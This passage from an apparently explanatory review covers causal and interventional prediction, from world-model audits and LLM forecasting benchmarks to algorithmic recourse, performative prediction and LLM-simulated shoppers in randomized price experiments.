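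In these tests, the correct answers come from the same theory that generates the training data. If a real economy departs from that theory, a predictor trained this way can reproduce the theory almost perfectly and still be wrong about the policy. Xu acknowledges that the generated data are needed most in conditions where they cannot be checked against real data.

Even a correct theory helped little when simplified. Xu made predictions with a linear approximation to the simplest economy, which is accurate near the economy's usual state. Under large shocks, its error was about 0.80, roughly twice that of the small neural network. Penalizing the network for violating some of the theory's equations did not help either, because its predictions already satisfied those equations on familiar data, and the equations left out the forward-looking decisions that matter on unfamiliar data.

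### Three checks on an imagined action

Simulated robots allow a more direct test, because a researcher can start one twice from the same position and change only the action. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) used this method to check whether world models predict the effects of actions correctly. These models turn camera images or other observations into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predict how the numbers will change.

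Most of the tests use Cheetah, a simulated robot that runs on two legs. The outcome is the speed of its torso after five time steps. For each starting position, Vakalis applied six different changes to the robot's motors. A prediction of the effect on speed could be wrong for several reasons, so the audit has three stages, or gates.

The first gate tests whether the robot's current speed can be read from the latent state. Vakalis fits a simple linear formula, called a probe, that estimates speed from the latent state, then tests it on new situations. If the probe fails, the audit stops, because a wrong speed forecast could then come from the probe rather than the simulator.

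At the second gate, the simulated robot carries out the action. The world model encodes the final observation, and the probe estimates the speed from that encoding. If the probe cannot detect the effect of an action the robot carried out, it is not a fair test of imagined actions.

Only the third gate tests the prediction. Starting from the same situation, the world model predicts the next five steps by itself, and the probe reads the speed from the predicted end state. Vakalis compares the resulting effect with the real one and with a prediction of no effect. Vakalis also measures the probe's error on the real end state, which shows how much of the error comes from the world model's prediction.

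The scores below are R² values. A perfect prediction scores 1, and in the last column a score below 0 means that predicting no effect would have been more accurate.

| Task and world model | Present state | Real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModel runs | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA runs | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
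| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModel runs | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

LeWorldModel learns by predicting video, without any information about the robot's task. On Cheetah, its squared errors were roughly four to seven times as large as those from predicting no effect. The probe detected the real effects only weakly, but that does not explain such a bad score, because a model that predicted no effect would have scored 0.

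The imagined change in the latent state as a whole had about the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity between 0.85 and 0.89 (1 means the directions are identical). But the part of the change that encodes speed had almost no relation to the real effect, and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. For example, suppose a latent state has two numbers, and the second encodes speed. An action changes them by (10, 1), but the model predicts (10, −2). The cosine similarity is 0.96, yet the predicted effect on speed has the wrong sign and is twice as large as the real one. High correlations of absolute gene expression hid wrong predictions in a similar way.

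The severe failure did not recur in PreJEPA, which predicts changes in the output of an existing image-recognition network. In its five runs, PreJEPA shrank the effects of actions towards zero instead of exaggerating them. It is therefore safer than LeWorldModel on this task, but hardly accurate, because its scores were close to those from predicting no effect. The imagined end states also gave larger errors than the real ones in all five runs.

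In Finger Spin, a robot finger spins a hinged object, and the quantity of interest is the hinge's speed. Three LeWorldModel runs differed only in their random starting values, yet one failed severely and the other two captured part of the effect. A developer who audited one run therefore could not assume that the next would behave the same way.

### Why ordinary scores can miss the fault

Developers commonly judge a world model by how well it predicts rewards, the points a robot earns for doing its task. Vakalis examined five sizes of TD-MPC2, a world model whose training includes reward prediction. On the Cheetah task, all five had small reward errors, between 0.03 and 0.09. Their errors in predicting the robot's movements varied much more, and models with larger movement errors generally earned less reward when they planned. The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards but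 the worst at predicting movements, and its performance collapsed. The pattern may not hold more widely, because these are five related models on one task.

Accurate forecasts of movement also don't guarantee accurate predictions of what actions do. LeWorldModel had less than half of TD-MPC2's error in forecasting movement, yet it failed severely when Vakalis isolated the effects of actions. A likely reason is that much of a running robot's movement over five steps follows from how it is already moving, so a model can predict that part well and still be wrong about the difference an action makes.

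The gates also mean that many audits end without a result. When Vakalis tested three newly trained TD-MPC2 models with another set of actions, none got past the first two gates. This outcome is not evidence for or against the models' predictions, and a developer would need a better probe to evaluate them. Vakalis also did not test whether choosing models by this audit would make robots perform better.

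### When disagreement between models is a warning

Developers often look for prediction errors by training an ensemble, which is several copies of a model trained from different random starting values. If the copies give different predictions for the same action, some of them must be wrong. But copies that agree may all be wrong in the same way.

In the school where attendance always matched preparation, if each copy of the predictor divided the 0.6 gap in pass rates differently between the two inputs, the copies would give different predictions for an unprepared student who attends, which would warn the head teacher. But if the fitting procedure penalized large coefficients, all the copies would estimate the effect of the class at about 0.3 instead of the true 0.1.

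Vakalis measured how well disagreement among the five PreJEPA runs predicted their errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a program trained to perform the task, but 0.03, almost no relationship, when the actions were random. In a more detailed test, disagreement predicted errors less well both when the robot started in less familiar situations and when it took less familiar actions. An ensemble may therefore give the least warning about unfamiliar interventions, where warnings are most needed.

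An obvious remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. This combination ranked PreJEPA's errors slightly better than disagreement alone. Vakalis applied the same formula, unadjusted, to new runs of two other world models. It did slightly worse than disagreement alone on both, with a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.39 against 0.42 for LeWorldModel. Distance alone did much worse. Disagreement is still worth checking because it can rank errors well over a whole test, but low disagreement is weak reassurance about an unfamiliar action.

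### Language models and the size of an effect

Large language models also make forecasts, and users can describe an intervention to them in words. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of these models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade, research and fight. The benchmark has 1,900 decision points from 475 simulated worlds. At each one, a language model reads reports on the game's recent history and forecasts quantities such as a civilization's population, treasury or number of cities.

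To measure the effect of an intervention, the researchers saved a game and continued it in separate copies. One had no change, one had a substantial change, and one had a placebo, a similar change that should matter little. A substantial change might destroy large cities, while the placebo destroyed small ones. Other changes added money, revealed the map or made a civilization's leader more aggressive. The language model made forecasts with and without the change, and the difference between the two forecasts was the predicted effect.

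The main score, called capture, compares predicted effects d̂ with the real effects d:

capture = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|.

Capture is 1 for a perfect set of predictions and 0 for predictions of no effect. If a change adds 10 cities and a model predicts 25, its capture is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. The model has the direction right, but its estimate is less accurate than a prediction of no effect. Capture is negative whenever a prediction in the right direction is more than twice the real effect.

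In the main setting, where the reports cover all civilizations, every model had negative capture, meaning it would have estimated the effects of the interventions more accurately by ignoring them. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, and Claude Opus 5 came closest to zero, at −0.08. GLM-5.3 made the best forecasts of quantities, with errors about 37 per cent smaller than those from extending recent trends, but its capture was still −0.25. Forecasting and capture were related, since more capable models tended to do better on both.

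The models were better at predicting the direction of an effect. Ten got it right in 54 to 65 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The eleventh scored 43 per cent, largely because the researchers counted its many missing answers as wrong. Among predictions with the right direction, 17 to 35 per cent, depending on the model, were more than twice the real effect. Others were far too small, so dividing every prediction by the same number would not correct the errors.

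Most models changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for substantial changes. GPT-5.6 Sol shifted its forecasts by an average of 0.17 in both cases, on a scale that makes different quantities comparable. Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to being told about a change. The targets are also noisy, because the game's randomness can make two copies of the game diverge for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Li and colleagues estimate that this noise limits even an ideal predictor to a capture of about 0.39. But noise does not explain scores below zero, because a model could avoid them by leaving its forecasts unchanged.

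GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when the researchers gave it a manual on the game's mechanics and on patterns from 447 other worlds, provided calculation tools, and let it reason more. Its capture rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and it responded much more to substantial changes than to placebos. The comparison does not show which of the three additions mattered most. When the researchers gave three smaller models a shorter note on how each type of change works, one improved in the main setting and two got worse.

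Li and colleagues also used four of the models as advisers to another model playing the game. Kimi K3 was the best forecaster, but plans made with its advice scored 0.66 points lower than plans the player revised alone. Advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the score by 1.40 and 1.28 points. With only four advisers and 36 worlds, this is weak evidence about which abilities make advice useful, but it is a reason to test advisers on the consequences of decisions as well as on forecasts.

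## Advice to rejected applicants that can invalidate itself

A bank or employer that uses a predictor to reject applicants can also use it to tell them what to change. Computer scientists call this algorithmic recourse. For example, a bank might advise a rejected applicant to raise their credit score by 50 points and reapply. The advice is valid if the bank then accepts people who follow it.

In the cases so far, an experimenter, a doctor or a government made the intervention, but with recourse the applicants make it themselves. If many of them follow the same advice, their new records enter the bank's training data for its next model, and the change they made may no longer improve their chances under that model.

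### Three ways to choose the advice

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. The company's model has two inputs: whether an applicant has a master's degree in software engineering, and how active they are on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Studying for the degree teaches people to program, so the degree is a cause of being qualified. GitHub activity is an effect of being qualified, because good programmers tend to publish more code. Both inputs predict who is qualified, so the company could advise a rejected applicant to change either one.

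The paper compares three methods of choosing the advice. Let x be the applicant's current record. L̂ = 1 means that the model accepts a record, and L = 1 means that the person is actually qualified. X′ and L′ are the record and the qualification after the person acts, c is the cost of the change, and t is the required chance of success.

- Counterfactual explanation: find the record x′ with the lowest cost c(x, x′) such that L̂(x′) = 1.
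- Causal recourse: find the action a with the lowest cost c(x, a) such that P(L̂(X′) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse: find the action a with the lowest cost c(x, a) such that P(L′ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest record that the model would accept and ignores how one change leads to another. If that record has both a degree and a little more GitHub activity, the applicant hears that they need both. Causal recourse accounts for the possibility that studying for the degree also raises GitHub activity, so the degree alone may be enough.

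Both methods aim to change the model's output, so either can recommend more GitHub activity if that is an easier way to change it. Some software posts contributions automatically every day, which raises an applicant's activity without teaching them anything. Researchers use "gaming" for a change that affects the prediction but not the outcome, and "improvement" for a change that affects the outcome itself. The last formula replaces the L̂(X′) in causal recourse with L′, so it recommends only actions likely to make the person qualified.

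### When many people follow the same advice

Suppose 100 applicants have high GitHub activity and 80 of them are qualified. The company interviews applicants with a given level of activity if the model estimates that at least 60 per cent of them are qualified, so it interviews all 100. Another 100 applicants have low activity, and 20 of them are qualified. The company rejects them and advises them to be more active on GitHub. They all install the software and reapply.

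Now 200 applicants have high activity and 100 of them are qualified. A model retrained on these records gives each of them a 50 per cent probability of being qualified, and the company rejects everyone, including the 80 qualified people it would have interviewed before. The new figure is the correct interventional probability, P(qualified | do(high activity)), for these 200 people. The old figure of 80 per cent was correct only while applicants' activity reflected their skill.

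The advice would have worked if fewer people had followed it. If 50 people follow it, 90 of the 150 active applicants are qualified, which is exactly the 60 per cent threshold. If more than 50 follow it, the share falls below the threshold. Someone who checked the advice on a handful of applicants, or before the company retrained its model, would have found nothing wrong.

Advice to earn a degree can still work after the predictor is retrained. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants with degrees are qualified, and that another 100 people, 20 of them qualified, then earn degrees. If the course raises the number of qualified people in the second group to 80, the share of degree holders who are qualified stays at 80 per cent. If it raises the number only to 40, the share falls to 60 per cent, and the company still interviews applicants with degrees.

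### Performative prediction and stability

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data the predictor is supposed to describe, as with the hospital scores that altered who received treatment. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalize this problem in general terms, writing D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when someone uses a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other parameters would have a lower average error on D(θ). Retraining a stable model on the data that results from its use returns the same model.

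They give the example of a bank that charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. To add numbers, suppose a group of borrowers would default 20 per cent of the time at the bank's lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds a quarter of a point to that default rate. A model that predicts 20 per cent leads to a default rate of 25 per cent. The bank retrains, predicts 25 per cent, and observes 26.25 per cent. With further retraining, the predictions settle at about 26.7 per cent, where they match the observed default rate.

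A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one the bank could use. If the bank predicted a default rate of 15 per cent, it would charge less, and 23.75 per cent of the group would default. That prediction is too low, but its average squared error is 0.189, compared with 0.196 at the stable point, because fewer defaults make the outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest error on the data it produces performatively optimal.

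Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and small changes to the model have a small enough effect on the data. In the bank's case, each round of retraining shrinks the gap between the current predictions and those of the stable model to a quarter of its previous size. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point to the default rate, the gap would grow with every round.

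Even if retraining converges, the final model may reject applicants who have already followed the advice. König and colleagues therefore call advice performatively valid if the best retrained model accepts every record that the original model accepted, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

### Two routes to invalidity

The paper's main theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the threshold for acceptance stays the same. Under these assumptions, advice can become invalid only if people act on an effect of the outcome or if the choice of who gets which advice depends on such an effect.

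The proof depends on whether knowing that someone followed advice reveals anything more about whether they are qualified, once their new record is known. If it doesn't, adding people who followed the advice to the training data does not change the chance that someone with an accepted record is qualified, so the retrained model still accepts that record. With GitHub activity, knowing that someone followed advice reveals a great deal, because an active applicant has an 80 per cent chance of being qualified if the activity is natural and a 20 per cent chance if it came from advice.

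Acting on an effect is especially risky when the advice asks for the smallest sufficient change. König and colleagues describe a psychiatric patient who asks to spend a day outside. Staff decide using a general score C and a short examination E of the patient's mood that day, where higher numbers mean lower risk. In their example, the patient's true condition is C plus random variation, E is the true condition plus more variation, and the model accepts anyone for whom C + E is at least zero. A patient with C = −1 therefore needs E = 1, and a patient with those scores normally has a 50 per cent chance of being well enough. If the patient reached E = 1 by giving different answers, the examination gives no information about their condition and the chance is 16 per cent. Since the threshold is 50 per cent, even a few such patients in the new data would make the retrained model reject that combination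 of scores.

Even advice to act on a cause can fail. In another of the paper's examples, a hidden trait called autonomy is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without one are active only if they are qualified. The company's threshold for accepting applicants is a 50 per cent chance of being qualified. It therefore accepts people with degrees, 55 per cent of whom are qualified, and rejects inactive people without degrees, who are all unqualified because their autonomy is below 0.55.

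If these rejected applicants earn a degree, only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, about 18 per cent of them, become qualified. The company had used GitHub activity to pick out people with low autonomy, but these applicants' records are now identical to those of other people with degrees, so it can no longer tell them apart. Once they make up a fifth of the people with degrees, the qualified share of people with degrees falls to about 48 per cent, and the retrained model rejects them all.

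König and colleagues prove that advice to act only on causes remains valid if either of two extra conditions holds. One is that the hidden influences are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, as a patient's mood might be. The other is that the old and new records carry the same information about those influences, as they do in many simple models, including linear models with additive noise.

### What the adviser has to know

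Improvement-focused advice requires knowledge that the predictor does not contain, including at least a causal graph showing which variables affect which. If writing code for GitHub also makes people better programmers, advice to write more is partly advice to improve. But the company's records could show the same correlation even if writing code has no effect on skill.

The company can estimate the average effect of an action among similar people with only a graph. To estimate the effect for one person, it needs a full structural causal model, with an equation for every variable. Suppose the company in the autonomy example recommends a degree only if the chance of success is at least 50 per cent. It would calculate 18 per cent for a rejected applicant from the full model and not recommend the degree. If it had only the graph, it would use the average of 55 per cent and give the advice that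 later fails.

König and colleagues tested the methods on five artificial datasets and on a causal model fitted to real data about students' first-year college grades. Each had one cause and one effect of the outcome. They retrained the decision model on data in which a third of the records came from people who had followed the advice. The table shows the change in followers' acceptance rate, in percentage points. For causal recourse, it gives the result with the full causal model and then with the graph alone.

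| Data | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, variation added | −94 | −93, −90 | 0 |
| Linear, variation multiplied | −85 | −85, −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, variation added | −88 | −87, −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, variation multiplied | −1 | −16, −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98, −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81, −79 | 0 |

Improvement-focused advice did better than the theory guarantees, since three of the artificial datasets do not meet the theory's condition about equal information. But the researchers made the effect easier to change than the cause so that the other two methods would recommend changing the effect. The experiments therefore show how badly such advice can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. The researchers also gave the methods the correct causal model, which a real company would not have, and simulated how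 people responded, even for the college data.

### Changing the model as well as the advice

A company could also stop using inputs that are easy to game. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, reports that using only causes as inputs can make a model stable without retraining, under certain conditions. In the hiring example, however, a model without GitHub activity could not identify good self-taught programmers.

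In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights on inputs instead of dropping inputs. Their method uses a causal model to predict how people will respond to the current weights, including any real change in their outcomes. It then refits the weights to the predicted data and repeats the process until the weights stop changing. On records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, the weights settled within a few rounds at every strength of response tested. On partly synthetic loan data, they did not settle when people responded strongly. The researchers simulated the responses and assumed that the causal model was known.

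### Robust advice and shifts from outside

Most earlier work on keeping advice valid considers models that change for other reasons, such as a new economy or a routine update. The usual remedy is to recommend a larger change, so that the applicant has some margin. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, choose the record x that minimises the worst case of

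loss(f_θ(x), 1) + λc(x, x₀)

over all models whose parameters θ lie within a distance α of the present ones. The first term is large if the model would reject x, the second is the cost of getting there from the present record x₀, and λ sets the balance between them. For linear models and most measures of distance, they prove that their algorithm finds the best such advice.

This protection depends on the model changing only a little. Suppose a model accepts people if 2 × activity is at least 6, so an activity level of 3 is enough. If the weight might fall from 2 to 1.5, the robust advice is to reach a level of 4. But if gaming makes activity useless as evidence and the retrained weight is 0, no level of activity is enough.

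Setting α to 2 would allow for that possibility, but it would also count against advice to earn a degree if the degree's weight were 2 or less. The distance limits how far the weights may move but does not reflect which inputs people can game. Kyaw and colleagues do not claim that it does, since they treat the change in the model as coming from outside.

### Sharing the burden of validity

Robust advice also makes applicants do more to allow for changes that the company decides on. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) found across 7,020 experimental runs on 39 datasets that advice that remained valid more often usually went with larger differences between demographic groups in the burden of rejection and recourse. They explain that robust advice steers people towards records that are common among successful applicants, and that these records mostly reflect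 how the majority lives. In hiring, such advice could favour formal degrees and so disadvantage self-taught programmers. Improvement-focused advice might have the same drawback if a degree is the only cause of skill that the company records.

They propose that companies share the burden when they update a model. Many different models are usually about equally accurate, and the company can choose one that keeps its earlier promises. If a randomly chosen good model would accept a particular follower with probability p, the chance that at least one of k such models would do so is

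1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.5 and three models, this is 87.5 per cent. In practice the company can use only one model for everybody, so Ganesh and colleagues choose the one that accepts the most applicants who followed the advice. This choice helped most when a moderate share of the advice would have stayed valid anyway, and very little when that share was close to zero.

Their experiments do not include shifts that the advice causes. They split each dataset into two halves and trained the updated models on the second, which contained nobody who had received advice. They leave the effects of advice on later data to future work.

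The hiring example suggests that the proposal is less likely to work as more applicants follow the advice. With 100 followers, half of the active applicants are qualified, so accepting them all would cause as many mistakes as rejecting them all. A company willing to relax its 60 per cent threshold could still choose a model that accepts them. With 300 followers, only 140 of 400 active applicants are qualified, so accepting them all would cause 260 mistakes and rejecting them all would cause 140. If the company has 1,000 applicants in total, the difference is 12 percentage points of accuracy, and no model that accepts the followers comes close to the best model's accuracy. In that case p is zero, and so is the chance of success for any k.

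A company could also keep such promises by retraining only on people who received no advice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists holding out part of the population as a way to get data that the model has not influenced. The retrained model would still reward GitHub activity, and applicants who followed the advice would get their interviews, but only 20 per cent of them would be qualified. Asking a company to stand by its advice is much easier if following the advice makes people better at the job.

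### When places are limited

Advice that makes applicants more skilled can still fail if they compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose the company has 100 interviews, and 100 rejected applicants earn degrees that make them as well qualified as the 100 it originally chose. The link between a degree and skill hasn't changed, but half of the 200 won't get an interview.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this on four real and two artificial datasets. The scoring model stayed the same, but the threshold rose as people improved their scores, which kept the accepted share constant. Advising everyone to reach the old threshold barely raised rejected applicants' overall chance of acceptance compared with giving no advice. Higher targets worked better but had a higher average cost. On one income dataset, allowing people to make larger changes raised the acceptance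 rate of those initially rejected from 9.6 to 51.4 per cent, while the average cost rose from 0.05 to 1.11 on the paper's scale. Giving everyone the same target achieved about the same acceptance rate at an average cost of 0.61.

Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated repeated rounds of applications in which people could fail to make the recommended change, wait before reapplying or give up. When the advice was to reach the latest threshold, only about 40 per cent of those who followed it and reapplied got a place. A program that learned to set higher targets could raise this above 80 per cent, but fewer people managed to follow its advice.

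Ceccon and colleagues keep the scoring model fixed, and Jabbari assumes that the link between people's records and their qualifications does not change, so neither simulation includes the damage that gaming does. König and colleagues' theorem covers that damage but holds the threshold fixed. A company that retrains its model and has few places faces both the damage from gaming and a changing threshold. Even with perfect advice, a company with places for 40 per cent of applicants could accept at most two-thirds of those it initially rejected, and only by displacing everyone it accepted the first time.

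## Language models standing in for shoppers in a price experiment

In an ordinary shop, a high price is evidence about the brand, the type of shop and the prices of rival products. When a researcher sets the price at random, it is no longer evidence about any of these, just as GitHub activity stopped being good evidence of skill once applicants raised it on a company's advice. A language model simulating a shopper in such an experiment may still treat the price as evidence, and its simulated purchases can then be badly wrong.

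Researchers and companies use language models as simulated participants because recruiting people is slow and expensive. They describe a person and a situation in a prompt, ask what the person would do, and can collect thousands of answers cheaply. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review the evidence that this works. In the largest comparison they cite, by Cui and colleagues, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects in 156 published experiments. But the models produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people.

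### Forty products at eleven prices

Sales records are a poor guide to the effect of a price because shops base prices on factors such as expected demand. Setting prices at random removes this problem, as the coin toss did for the revision class. Shoppers who see a price of $4 then have, on average, the same incomes, habits and memories of past prices as shoppers who see $8.

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, ran such an experiment on people and on a language model. They chose 40 products from an American supermarket, including cola, eggs and batteries, and gave each 11 possible prices, from zero to twice its regular price. They asked 1,000 people whether they would buy each product at a randomly drawn price, and excluded nine who failed attention checks. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a similar question 50 times for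 each combination of product and price, for a total of 22,000 simulated decisions.

People bought less as the price rose, but the model's average demand curve was an inverted U, in which purchases first rose with the price and then fell. The curve kept its shape when the researchers left out the price of zero, which is unusual and might have skewed the model's responses.

They also asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt. When they raised the stated price, the model gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiry date. In a real experiment, none of these would depend on a randomly drawn price.

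### How a lower price can appear to reduce demand

Suppose a carton of yogurt is either fresh or old (about to expire), and the prompt doesn't specify which. At $4, 80 per cent of shoppers would buy a fresh carton and 20 per cent an old one. At $8, the figures are 60 and 10 per cent. In the experiment, nine cartons in ten are fresh whatever price the researcher draws. In ordinary shops, half of the $4 cartons are old because shops mark down old cartons.

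| Price | Share fresh in the experiment | Purchases in the experiment | Share fresh in ordinary shops | Purchases in ordinary shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 90% | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| $8 | 90% | 55% | 90% | 55% |

A model that has learned from ordinary shops will output 50 per cent for the lower price and 55 per cent for the higher one, so a price cut appears to reduce demand. As with the head teacher's predictor, the weights are wrong, because the model averages over the unstated situation s using P(s | price) instead of P(s).

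Gui and Toubia show that the model's assumptions change with the price and that its demand curve is wrong, but they do not measure how much of the error comes from these assumptions. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the simulation with the larger GPT-4o and asked it to write out its reasoning. The demand curve was again an inverted U. At a price of zero, the written reasoning was that the price might be an error and that the shopper should not buy. This is consistent with the assumptions causing the error in the curve, although Hullman and colleagues warn that written reasoning can omit factors that affect a model's answer.

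The problem also arises outside pricing. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated trial of two health-coaching programs, one more technical than the other. The prompt describes the user only as a 30-year-old man. The model may respond to the technical program as a serious athlete and to the other as someone less active. If the second user reports more satisfaction, the second program may be better, or that user may be easier to please. Lin and colleagues call this change in the simulated person "user drift".

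They propose detecting it by asking about something the treatment could not have changed, such as the user's race or background. The difference between the two sets of answers is the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(z | coach 1) − P(z | coach 2)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers z. If 70 per cent of users with the first coach say that they played sport at school, and 40 per cent of those with the second do, the distance is 0.3. It should be close to zero, apart from sampling noise. Lin and colleagues found evidence of drift in several major families of models. A small distance is weaker evidence that all is well, because the question may have little to do with the traits that drifted.

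### Adding details to the prompt

One remedy is to specify details that the model would otherwise fill in. Gui and Toubia generated 500 shoppers for each product, with attributes such as age, income and household size, and kept each shopper the same at every price. The demand curve improved but was still wrong.

The researchers then also fixed the price of a competing product. In their Coca-Cola example, both drinks normally cost $8.26. With the rival's price in the prompt, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it if it cost more. Real demand falls more gradually, because many people prefer one drink or don't check the other's price.

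Statisticians adjust for a competing price in human data after people have made their choices, so the adjustment can't affect the choices. In a simulation, the competing price is part of the prompt that produces the choice, and the model may give it more weight than a shopper would. Psychologists use the term focalism for this excessive attention to whatever a question mentions.

In another test, Gui and Toubia compared simulated answers with those of a separate group of people who had taken part in the same price experiment and filled in long questionnaires. They measured the mean absolute error, the average gap between the simulated and real purchase probabilities. With 14 demographic details in the prompt, the error was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily each person spends money cut it to 0.097. As the researchers added measures such as risk aversion, numeracy and environmental attitudes,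 the error rose to 0.203 with 25 details, then fell to 0.193 with 30.

Focalism is a plausible reason for the increase, but the test can't distinguish it from other effects of a longer prompt. Whatever the cause, one well-chosen detail helped enormously and later ones did harm, and researchers could only find out when to stop adding details by comparing the results with human answers.

Lin and colleagues choose details more systematically. They ask simulated users in both versions of an experiment about a trait that might have drifted, pick one of the answers at random, and write it into the user's description for both versions. They repeat this until the total variation distance is small enough. Adding traits closely related to the treatment and outcome substantially reduced the bias, while adding less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

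### Telling the model about the experiment

Researchers usually don't tell human participants what is being varied, in case they change their behaviour to suit the experiment. Most simulations copy this practice. Gui and Toubia instead told the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and did not know about the random draw.

Some inferences that shoppers draw from a price are part of its effect on sales and belong in the results. For example, a real shopper may suspect that very cheap ham has gone off. The simulation should let the shopper's beliefs respond to the price while keeping the ham and the shopper's past the same. A sensible way to ask for this is to tell the model that the customer doesn't know about the random draw.

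The new prompt reduced the error in every GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The reductions ranged from 1 per cent to over 60 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, so its simulated probabilities were still off by about 40 percentage points on average.

The cause of the improvement is less certain because the new prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Small changes in wording can greatly affect a model's answers. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to show.

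Kong and colleagues' replication helps isolate the effect of describing the experiment, because it kept the customer role and added only an introduction containing that description. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. None of the five reproduced the human pattern of falling demand with the original prompt, but all did with the introduction. GPT-4o's curve fell from near 100 per cent at the lowest prices to about 40 per cent at the highest. This is good evidence that describing the experiment corrects the direction of the curve. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a curve can slope down and still be far from the human one.

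Describing the design to the models was not always enough in experiments where people have to interpret each other's behaviour. In one, a long queue suggests that better-informed customers think a product is good. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 reproduced the human results from the description, but GPT-4o and Claude did not. All the models succeeded when Kong and colleagues also told them how to reason, but this guidance was based on the original researchers' explanation of the human results. As Kong and colleagues acknowledge, someone running a new experiment to test an explanation cannot put that explanation in the prompt.

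### Whether a better model would be enough

Gui and Toubia argue that improving the model cannot remove the underlying problem. A shopper's behavior Y has the distribution P(Y | do(price = 4)) when a researcher sets the price to $4, and P(Y | price = 4) when the price happens to be $4. These distributions usually differ. If a researcher uses the same prompt to ask about both situations, the model gives the same answer for both, so at least one answer is wrong whenever the distributions differ.

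The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish which answer will be wrong. A model that treated every question about a purchase as part of an experiment would work for a researcher who only ran experiments, but not for people who wanted to know about ordinary shops. Developers could therefore make the original prompt work by training a model to interpret it as part of an experiment.

To test this, Gui and Toubia fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human answers for three groups of products and measured its error on a fourth. They then repeated the training with an additional 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which contained no cases of people deciding not to buy. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

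| Training | Tested with the customer prompt | Tested with the design described |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, customer prompt | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design described | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, customer prompt | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design described for the survey | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Training on the survey reduced the error on the ambiguous prompt from 0.532 to 0.134, far more than describing the design did without training. So a better model can give much better answers to an ambiguous question if its training favours the intended meaning.

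This stopped working with the Amazon records when both kinds of data used the customer prompt. The model had little basis for distinguishing questions about the experiment from questions about ordinary purchases, and its error rose to 0.233. When the researchers described the experiment's design while testing the same model, the error fell to 0.126. This supports the argument about ambiguity, though the model may just have learned to associate the customer prompt with the Amazon records. A label with no causal meaning, such as "survey A", might have worked as well, but the researchers did not test one.

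General-purpose models learn from both experiments and ordinary records, so they are closer to the model trained on mixed data. Even when the prompt doesn't disclose the experimental design, a model can still produce a plausible demand curve. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a prompt sent the simulated shopper to a store to buy nappies, with a choice of brands, and demand mostly fell as the price rose. Someone who has come to buy nappies has less reason to read a low price as a warning and buy nothing. However, the curve shows only how the model behaves, because the study used the model's own choices as ground truth.

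### When simulated answers can replace human ones

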